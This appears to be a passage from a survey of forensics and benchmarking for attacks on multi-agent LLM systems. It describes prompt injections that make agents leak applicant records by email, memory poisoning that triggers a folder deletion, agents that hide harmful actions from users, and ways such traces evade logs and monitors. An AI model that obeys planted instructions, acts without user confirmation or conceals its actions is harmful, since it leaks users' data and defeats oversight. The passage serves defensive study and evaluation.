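Li, Zhang and colleagues propose a four-stage audit for such graphs: find a suspicious event, trace backwards to its source, trace forwards to its effects, and judge whether the path broke a rule. Here the suspicious event is the email, L, and tracing backwards from it leads through J, I, H, G and F to the planted record at A.

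On that path, the planted text travels over data links until event I, then over a control link from I to J. This is the boundary laundering described earlier. Up to event I, the orchestrator's interpreter still has a record that the summary came from a tool, but the request to the notification agent doesn't include that record. An investigator with only the notification agent's log would therefore trace the email no further than the orchestrator.

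Tracing forwards from A also leads to event K. The Slack message to Julie contains the planted instruction too, so if she has an assistant that reads her messages, the attack may continue in a system that this graph doesn't cover. The path is easy to judge here because the user asked only for a Slack message to Julie.

The graph identifies the source less precisely than it appears to. Event F returned all the applicants' records together, and the summary merged them. If nobody has noticed the planted instruction, the links lead back only to the whole set of records, not to a particular applicant.

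### Testing the suspected cause

The graph shows that the notification agent read the planted instruction and then sent the email, but it doesn't prove that the instruction caused the email. Event I also contained the orchestrator's own wording, which the model might have misread, and a second applicant could have planted something that the investigator missed. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing a suspected path by replaying the run under controlled conditions or removing part of it.

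It's best to remove as little as possible. If the investigator deletes the database agent's whole reply, the email probably won't be sent, but the summary won't be written either, because there is nothing left to summarise. Replacing only the planted sentence with harmless text leaves the rest of the job intact. If the email then isn't sent, that is much stronger evidence that the planted sentence triggered it.

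*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for links between agents. It either removes a link or keeps it and replaces its messages with filler that suits the sender's role but contains no information. Removing the link tests whether the team relies on that connection, and the filler tests whether the team relies on what the messages contain. For an injection, the second test is usually closer to what the investigator wants to know.

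Investigators need to test memory in the same way. In another attack staged by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the attacker told the agent to delete its working folder, disguising the command as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule as a user preference, retrieved it in a later session and deleted the folder. To test whether the saved entry caused the deletion, an investigator would restore the memory as it was before the later session, remove the entry and run the session again.

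The investigator could start a replay partway through by giving the notification agent the recorded request with the planted sentence removed, without running the other two agents again. This takes little compute and tests only the last handoff. A full replay from event A is slower but also tests whether the planted text still appears in a new summary, which may be worded differently. Either way, the investigator must use a simulated email tool, or the replay may repeat the leak.

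Random variation makes a single replay almost worthless. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same input can lead to an email in one run and none in the next. Suppose the original attack works with probability p. If the removal made no difference at all, the chance of seeing no attack in n independent runs would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 30% of the time will fail three times in a row by chance about a third of the time. The investigator needs nine clean runs to bring that chance below 5%, or 59 if the attack works 5% of the time. The investigator also has to repeat the original run to estimate the attack's success rate, because a single incident isn't enough.

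Li, Domico and colleagues avoided much of this variation by running their agents at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. This suits an experiment, but an investigator who uses it on a system that normally runs at a higher temperature is testing somewhat different behaviour. Replays also require the same model version. The GPT-Red results showed that an attack that works on one version can fail most of the time on a later one, so a replay on the newer model could make the instruction that caused the attack look harmless.

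Even repeating the test many times can mislead an investigator if there are two causes. If two applicants planted the same instruction, removing either record leaves the other, and the email still goes out. An investigator who removed one record at a time would conclude that neither mattered. To avoid this mistake, the investigator can remove suspect records together as well as singly, and can also add one planted record to a clean database to see whether the email goes out.

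### What the tools observe and find

Some tools predict attacks before a multi-agent system runs, and others monitor the system while it runs. Agent-BOM, built by Li, Zhang and colleagues, is used afterwards to reconstruct what happened.

| Tool | What it observes | How its developers tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAG | A description of the system and a list of known model weaknesses | Two applications running on GPT-4o-mini | Its graphs included the attacks the researchers had devised |
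| MESA | The links between agents and how much ordinary tasks depend on them | False information on one link at a time | In customer service, the top 10% of links covered 33.9% of successful attacks |
| SAIGuard | Each message before delivery | Four types of attack on four topologies | Average attack success fell from 34.6% to 5.4% |
| PropGuard | Messages, memory and tool results over several rounds | Five attack settings on four topologies | The share of agents compromised fell from 23–56% to 5–21% |
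| Agent-BOM | Logs and added recordings from a run | Four staged attacks in OpenClaw | It reconstructed all four |

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) draws a graph of possible attacks by adding rules about agents to an existing tool for analysing computer networks. Under one rule, an agent is open to prompt injection if it takes the user's input, its model has a suitable known weakness, and nothing cleans the input. Other rules describe how the weakness passes to the next agent. For a trip planner with three agents, the graph ran from an injected request, through a malicious travel site, to an itinerary that would send the traveller to a dangerous place.

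The tests show that ATAG can represent attacks its developers already had in mind, but not that it can find new ones. The rules they publish for both applications begin at the agent that receives the user's request. In the applicant example, the planted text enters through the database agent, so ATAG would need another rule to find the attack. ATAG's database of weaknesses also had only 44 entries. ATAG is useful for deciding where to put logging, but an investigator can't use it to find out what happened in a particular run.

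MESA ranks the links between agents by how much damage a false message on each would do. Li, Domico and colleagues tested it mainly on a customer-service team of five agents, each of which sees only the records its role requires. They replaced the messages on one link with plausible but false information, and counted an attack as successful if the team then failed a task it had previously got right. The most harmful fifth of the links accounted for 59% of the successful attacks.

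MESA predicts those links without seeing any attacks. It combines measures of the network's shape with the removal and filler tests on ordinary tasks. Its top 10% of links covered 33.9% of the successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for links chosen at random and 39.6% for a perfect ranking. The random links covered more than 10%, probably because the teams are small. A chain of five agents has only four links, so its top 10% rounds up to one link in four.

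Adding the filler test to the measures of network shape raised the share of attacks covered by the top fifth of links by 19 percentage points, while adding the removal test raised it by 14. A company that can't log or replay everything could start with the links MESA ranks highest. An attacker could also use the ranking to choose targets. False messages on the two top-ranked links changed the result 48% of the time, compared with 35% for two random links.

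These results come from open-weight models of at most 27 billion parameters. Attacks were much rarer when every agent had the same information, since the agents could check one another. The researchers inserted the false messages themselves, so the ranking doesn't show whether an attacker could get a false message onto any of the links.

SAIGuard tries to stop a harmful message before an agent reads it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, trained a small neural network on harmless runs to estimate how a message would change the state of each agent and of the whole team. A second network tries to reconstruct those states. It does this well for states like those it saw in training, so a large error suggests that something is wrong. SAIGuard raises an alarm when the error exceeds

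threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

where the median comes from the errors in harmless runs and MAD is the median distance of those errors from it. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the errors follow a bell curve. A few odd training runs barely move this threshold, whereas they could shift one based on the average.

The improvement was largest for attacks through memory, whose success rate fell from 51.2% to 3.4%. These results are not directly comparable with PropGuard's, because Shi and colleagues measure attacks on the whole system, while Yan and colleagues count compromised agents.

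An alarm from SAIGuard identifies a suspicious message but not where its content originated. When SAIGuard finds a corrupted message between two agents, it discards the message and has the sender write it again, on the assumption that the sender is honest and someone interfered on the way. This repair would fail in the applicant attack, because the orchestrator is honest but would paste in the same summary again. SAIGuard would have to catch the planted text when it first entered the system.

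PropGuard traces an attack backwards from its visible effects. It treats each agent in each round as one event and gives every event a risk score based on the agent's response. Starting from the three events with the highest scores, a small model trained for this search follows links to neighbouring events and decides when to stop. Another model then classifies each collected event as harmful or not. PropGuard repairs the earliest harmful events, for instance by cleaning an agent's memory, and reruns everything that depended on them.

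In one example, eight agents discussed a multiple-choice question, and three of them had been told to push a wrong answer. All eight ended up agreeing on it. PropGuard then regenerated the attackers' first responses and reran the later discussion, and the group gave the correct answer. This resembles a removal test, and it's a good sign that PropGuard had found a real cause. A discussion is easy to rerun, but rerunning it can't recover confidential records that an agent has already emailed.

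Agent-BOM builds the most complete graph. It separates an agent's lasting parts, such as its model, tools and memory, from the events of a run, and links the two so that an investigator can see which tool or memory entry an action used. Each event and link also includes details such as where a value came from, whether the sender was authenticated and whether the user confirmed an action. In one of the four staged attacks, a malicious agent persuaded a second agent to store a memory that it could send emails without asking the user. When a user later requested an email, the second agent sent it without confirmation, and the graph linked that decision to the memory entry and the malicious agent's system prompt.

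The evidence for Agent-BOM is still limited. Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote ten rules based on a list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, then staged attacks covering the same ten risks. Four reconstructed attacks show that the method can work, but not how often it would miss an attack or flag a harmless run as an attack.

### Which agent is to blame?

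Companies often want a trace to identify the agent and step that caused a failure. PropGuard comes closest to doing this. It treats a harmful event as a source if no earlier harmful event leads to it. Yan and colleagues planted the simulated attacks themselves, so they knew the true sources, and they report that PropGuard found most of them.

One PropGuard example shows why suspicious behaviour is a poor guide to finding attackers. The attackers' memories had been poisoned, but the honest agents they had influenced received higher risk scores, so blaming the agent with the highest score would have been wrong. PropGuard's three starting points were all victims. By following the links between agents and reading their messages, it still found every attacker, but it also flagged one innocent agent.

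Finding the source also doesn't settle what to fix. In the applicant attack, the earliest harmful event inside the system is the query result, so a search for the source would point to the database agent or its tool. Cleaning that result would repair this run, but the weakness that let the instruction become a command is in the orchestrator's handoff, at event I, and would still be there for the next applicant. The notification agent sent the email, but it was following what looked like its user's request. An incident report that names a single agent as the cause would leave out most of these details.

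### Where a trace breaks

Searching the logs for the attacker's text is the simplest way to trace an attack, but it fails when an agent rewords the text. In AgentLeak, searching for planted markers alone missed most of the leaks, and in Microsoft Research's "onboarding buddy" attack, the attacker's words didn't need to reach the second agent. Another method is to compare meanings using numerical representations of the text. Li, Domico and colleagues tried this to measure whether the information in a message was available elsewhere in the recipient's context, but dropped the measure because it mostly reflected how many other messages the recipient had. PropGuard uses a language model to judge the content, which handles rewording better but can also make mistakes.

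A missing record breaks the path used to trace an attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the graph will be incomplete if a framework doesn't record memory access or messages between agents. An instruction that passes through a KV cache leaves no text message to record, and Shi and colleagues limit SAIGuard to text.

Attackers may also tamper with the log. Agent-BOM assumes that nobody can alter its recordings, but an attacker who controls the monitoring service could alter them. Even an attacker who controls only one agent can make it write a false account of what it did. Software outside the agents should therefore keep the log, ideally recording at both ends of each link, so that a forged entry at one end conflicts with the entry at the other.

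Full logs are a target for attackers because they hold many copies of sensitive data. In the harmless applicant run, the complete records appear in three messages: the query tool's reply, the database agent's answer and the orchestrator's request for a summary. A log that stored each message both as sent and as received would hold the records six times, including fields that the final summary left out. A company could instead keep only a cryptographic fingerprint of each message, which would confirm whether the message had arrived unchanged. But a fingerprint can't show that one message paraphrases another, so the company would lose the evidence it needs to trace reworded injections.

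The path is hardest to follow when it crosses into another organisation, which typically keeps its own logs. If the notification agent belonged to an outside supplier, the orchestrator owner's graph would end at event I. The supplier's graph would begin there, with a request that looked legitimate. To join the two graphs, the companies would need to have arranged a shared run number and an agreement to disclose the relevant messages before the attack.

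## What do reported attack success rates measure?

An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, but researchers define both in different ways. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations of multi-agent security and found that 13 calculate such a rate. They warn that a rate of 60% in one benchmark and 60% in another may be based on different events, so ranking or averaging them requires checking the definitions first.

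### One set of runs, three rates

Suppose a tester runs the applicant system ten times, each time with the same planted instruction to email the records to an outsider. The instruction must pass from the database agent to the orchestrator, and then to the notification agent. In five runs, the database agent leaves the instruction out of its answer. In four, the instruction reaches the notification agent, which refuses to send the email. In the remaining run, the notification agent sends the email.

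| What happened | Runs | Handoffs that carried the instruction | Agents that passed it on or obeyed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database agent dropped it | 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 15 |
| The notification agent refused | 4 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 12 |
| The email went out | 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 10 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 30 |

The attack success rate is 50% per message, 37% per agent and 10% per run, and all three figures are correct. A company that wants to know how often its data would leak needs the per-run rate, while an engineer deciding where to put a filter may care more about the per-message rate.

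As in the ReMAS tests, the overall rate does not show where the failed attacks stopped. Suppose that in a second system the database agent drops the instruction in nine of ten runs, and the email goes out in the tenth. That system would also have a per-run rate of 10%. But in the first system the instruction reached the notification agent in half the runs, and the orchestrator may have saved it to shared memory on the way.

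Published results can differ just as much. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of colluding agents, each of which was supposed to call a malicious tool. When GPT-4o agents took turns in a fixed order, the attack succeeded 6% of the time if success required both calls, and 48% if one call was enough.

A more recent benchmark, *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026), reports two rates for each attack. It covers attackers who take part legitimately in a multi-agent task but misuse what they are allowed to publish or send. In one finance task, a coordinator must find out whether a batch of payments has been approved. The attacker's service has a misleading description, and the local attack succeeds if the coordinator chooses that service. Harm follows only if the agent that prepares the payments accepts the service's answer without checking it.

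Local attacks often succeeded at least 90% of the time, but the share of those successes that led to harm ranged from 7.1% to 100%, depending on the attack, the protocol and the model. These attacks would look about equally dangerous from the local rates alone.

Having two rates also makes it easier to see what a defence does. On the finance tasks, a guard that checked whether each message had the authority it claimed cut local success from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of local successes that caused harm from 65.5% to 31.2%. Multiplying the two rates shows that the share of harmful runs fell from roughly 56% to 17%. These figures are approximate because Liu and colleagues averaged the two rates separately. The guard also stopped some tasks from finishing.

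### Did the other agents make a difference?

A high success rate in a multi-agent system doesn't show that having several agents caused the problem. Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which interaction can bear on a failure, and each calls for its own comparison:

- Inherited: the failure is about as bad without the other agents. The test is to give a single agent the same task, tools and planted text. If one agent that can both query the database and send email leaks the records as often as the team does, the team has inherited the weakness.
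- Amplified: a single agent can fail too, but in the team the attack succeeds more often, reaches further, lasts longer or gains more authority. The same comparison would show this. Naik and colleagues made one when they found that a database agent on GPT-4.1 leaked several times as often behind an orchestrator.
- Created by combination: each part is safe alone, and the failure appears only when they meet. Suppose half of an instruction is in an applicant's record and the other half is in a calendar entry. The tester needs runs with the first half, runs with the second half and runs with both.
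- Existing only between agents: the thing under threat has no meaning for one agent. If three agents are supposed to vote independently on a shortlist, two of them can secretly coordinate. Here the tester keeps the group and changes the relation, for instance by cutting the channel between those two while leaving them the same information.

It is hard to compare a team of agents fairly with a single agent. The single agent needs the same model, tools and information as the team, but it will usually have a longer context and a different prompt. AgentLeak had this problem because its two-agent version also used more structured prompts.

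Most evaluations don't make the relevant comparison. In the audit, 21 works studied an inherited or amplified effect, but only six compared the team with a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works on a team, but not whether it would have worked as well on one agent. The audit found that 36 works needed another comparison, in which the relation between agents varies, and 12 of them had one. The two groups overlap. The survey's table of individual works records the strongest comparison in each, and 23 of the 44 have one of these two comparisons.

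In Agent-Canary-Mas, which is newer than the audit, Liu and colleagues pair every malicious run with a harmless one that has the same task, agents, tools and links. This is a good way to show that the attacker's change caused the harm. But both runs have several agents, so comparing them still can't show whether a single agent would have done any better.

The audit found a similar shortage of evidence about causes. Twenty of the 44 works used full execution traces, and only one of those, Agent-BOM, produced an explicit graph of which events depended on which. A work needs such a graph if it claims to show how an attack spread, but not if it reports only final outcomes. Liu and colleagues measured how much this kind of information helped a model identify the culprit in harmful runs. The model's average F1 score was 29.7% with the protocols' own logs and 95.5% with records that also linked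 each message to its later use and effects.

Forty-two of the 44 works also kept the system's membership fixed. The other two let agents create new agents, but under a single administrator. A company can therefore learn little from these results about a system that strangers' agents can join and leave. Only 18 works gave the exact number of agents, and a per-agent rate is hard to interpret without that number.

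These counts depend on how Yang and colleagues read and classified the papers, but another review's findings are consistent with them. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that had released code, data or other material, along with 11 benchmarks. They found mostly single-agent tests, inconsistent metrics and few defences tested against attackers who adapt. They caution that this describes the works they selected rather than the whole field.

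### Four benchmarks, four kinds of success

Two other benchmarks show how widely definitions can differ. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,356 test cases on six well-known multi-agent designs. In its attacks, a compromise of one agent spreads to others that trust its output, which *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma and King, 2025) calls agent cascading injection. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) attacked the A2A protocol itself, using the A2A project's sample system adapted to travel, healthcare and finance.

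| Benchmark | Attacker | What counts as a success | Evidence used | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | Poisons one agent's inputs, role description or messages | A task in which the attacker's goal is achieved | The final response | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B |
| TAMAS | A user, a poisoned tool result, or one or two compromised agents | Often a call to a malicious tool; for some attacks, a misleading output or failed task | Logs of the run | Ten, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash |
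| A2ASecBench | A user or a registered agent | A trial that meets the test for that attack; there are six tests | Timeouts, marker strings and choices of agent, among others | Mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Agent-Canary-Mas | A legitimate participant | A local deviation, and separately any harm that follows | Messages, tool results and the state of the task | GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 |

The most alarming figures come from A2ASecBench, where five of the six attacks succeeded 100% of the time in all three settings. In one of these five, a malicious agent returns a document containing a script that could run in the user's browser. The attack counts as successful if a document containing a marker string reaches the client agent. This shows a real weakness, the failure to filter the document, but it doesn't show that the script would run in a browser.

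The sixth attack, in which fake agents imitate a real one, succeeded about 82% of the time. In each trial, an agent had to pick the genuine description from a set that included ten fakes. An agent choosing at random would be wrong 91% of the time with ten fakes but only 50% of the time with one, so the 82% depends heavily on how many fakes the researchers included.

TAMAS sorts each run into one of four outcomes: an immediate refusal, a refusal partway through, no refusal but a failed attack, and a successful attack. This is more informative than a single rate, but the third group mixes different behaviours. An agent that ignored the injection and did the user's job would seem to belong there, as would one that tried to follow the injection and failed. When GPT-4o agents under an orchestrator read a poisoned tool result, the attack succeeded in 8% of runs, and 90% fell into the third group.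 The benchmark's safety score penalises both behaviours, even though the first is what the user wanted.

ACIArena has a measure of spread as well as a success rate. It averages the success rates of attacks that start from different agents, and gives each agent a weight equal to its distance from the final response:

PVI = Σ (Lᵢ × ASRᵢ) / Σ Lᵢ

The propagation vulnerability index (PVI) is a weighted average of ASRᵢ, the attack success rate when agent i is malicious, where the weight Lᵢ is the smallest number of steps from agent i to the final response. Suppose attacks succeed 60% of the time from an agent one step away and 20% of the time from an agent three steps away. The plain average is 40%, but the PVI is (1 × 60 + 3 × 20) / 4 = 30%. If the two success rates were swapped, the average would stay at 40% but the PVI would rise to 50%, because the attack would work better from the more distant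 agent. Both success rates are still measured from the final response, so an attack that took over four agents but failed at the fifth would add nothing to the PVI.

Results from ACIArena also show that a single success rate for all attacks can mislead. One simple defence repeats the user's task to the agents to keep them focused on it. On programming tasks in a system called MetaGPT, it cut the success rate of attempts to hijack the system from 79% to 10%, but the rate for attempts to steal data rose from 60% to 72%. An and colleagues suggest that repeating the task reinforced the theft instructions because they were embedded in the legitimate task.

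### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test sends every system the same prewritten attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attack after seeing how the system responds, ideally with knowledge of the system's defences. Real attackers can often adapt at least a little.

The public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues is the largest adaptive test discussed here, although it covered single agents, not teams. Contestants saw the agent's response to each attempt, could change their text and try again, and submitted an attempt for judging when they thought it had worked. They succeeded against all 13 models.

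The success rate depends on the denominator. About 3% of all attempts succeeded, but 12.8% of those that contestants submitted for judging did. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per attempt, yet contestants found at least one working attack on it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). They found one on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The share of scenarios with a working attack matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

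In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those, for an official rate of 8.5%. If the harmful action is an irreversible payment, the 16% is more relevant.

Dziemian and colleagues then made a fixed test from the competition by collecting 2,679 successful attacks and running each one against every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester with only the Qwen attacks would have measured a success rate of zero on Opus, even though contestants who could adapt to Opus had already broken it in 13 scenarios.

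To limit misuse, the organisers published only 95 attacks from this collection, each of which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Because the organisers chose the attacks this way, any of those closed models should score at or near zero on the public set.

An attack success rate of 0% can also mean that the system was too incompetent to do what the attacker wanted. In ACIArena, a design called CAMEL running on GPT-4o-mini had a hijacking rate of 0% on medical questions, but it answered only 7% of them correctly when not under attack. An and colleagues conclude that it may have failed to carry out the injected instructions. AutoGen, another design, answered 67% correctly when not under attack and was hijacked 47% of the time.

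When many attack attempts all fail, the result puts a statistical upper limit on the true success rate, but only for attacks like those tested. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have already beaten defences whose developers had reported an attack success rate of 0%. The same caution applies to GPT-5.5's zero on MultiAgentDojo.

Fixed tests are still useful. They are easy to repeat, so a company can use one to check that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. They are also fairer for comparing systems, because the result of an adaptive test depends on the attackers' skill and persistence. In the competition, the four most widely applicable families of attack were each written by a different person. If those four people had not entered, several models might have looked safer.

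An adaptive test can also exaggerate the danger. The contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems right for less informed attackers, but a better attacker could exceed those rates. GPT-Red did far better than people on OpenAI's replica of the competition.

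### What a report should state

Yang and colleagues ask researchers to name the unit in the rate itself, as in "per-run attack success rate", and to define the event it counts. They also want each run to record the model, the execution settings, the state of the environment and the version of whatever judged the result. Together with the problems above, this suggests a fairly short list:

- Who the attacker is, what they know and control, how many tries they get, and whether they adapted the attack to this system and its defences.
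- How many attempts there were, what counted as one, and which runs the researchers left out. Liu and colleagues, for example, exclude a pair if either run fails to finish.
- How far the failed attacks got, and how well the system did its ordinary work.
- Which single-agent or relation comparison supports any claim that interaction made things worse.
- The number of agents, their links, tools, permissions and roles, and what was in memory at the start. Roles are easy to leave out, but An and colleagues found that an attack that almost always worked with one set of roles could largely fail with another, even though the topology was the same.
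- How the researchers judged success, and how often the judge was wrong. Kavathekar and colleagues compared their judging model with human labels on 140 logs. It matched them perfectly for prompt injection, but its F1 score was only 75% for agents that deliberately contradict each other.

Reported success rates can also depend on which judge is used. In Agent-Canary-Mas, the model that runs the agents also judges the less clear-cut outcomes, so a difference in success rate between two models may partly reflect how each one judges. Using the same judge on all the logs would separate these effects.

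Repeating a test exactly also requires the attacks, and researchers have good reasons not to publish working ones. Dziemian and colleagues released their scenarios and testing software, gave the full data to the British and American government AI institutes, and offer to run the complete set of attacks on request. Other teams can therefore try their own attacks under the same conditions, but must ask Dziemian and colleagues to run the original ones. Running each attack once isn't enough, because many of the successful attacks failed when they were tried again on the same model.
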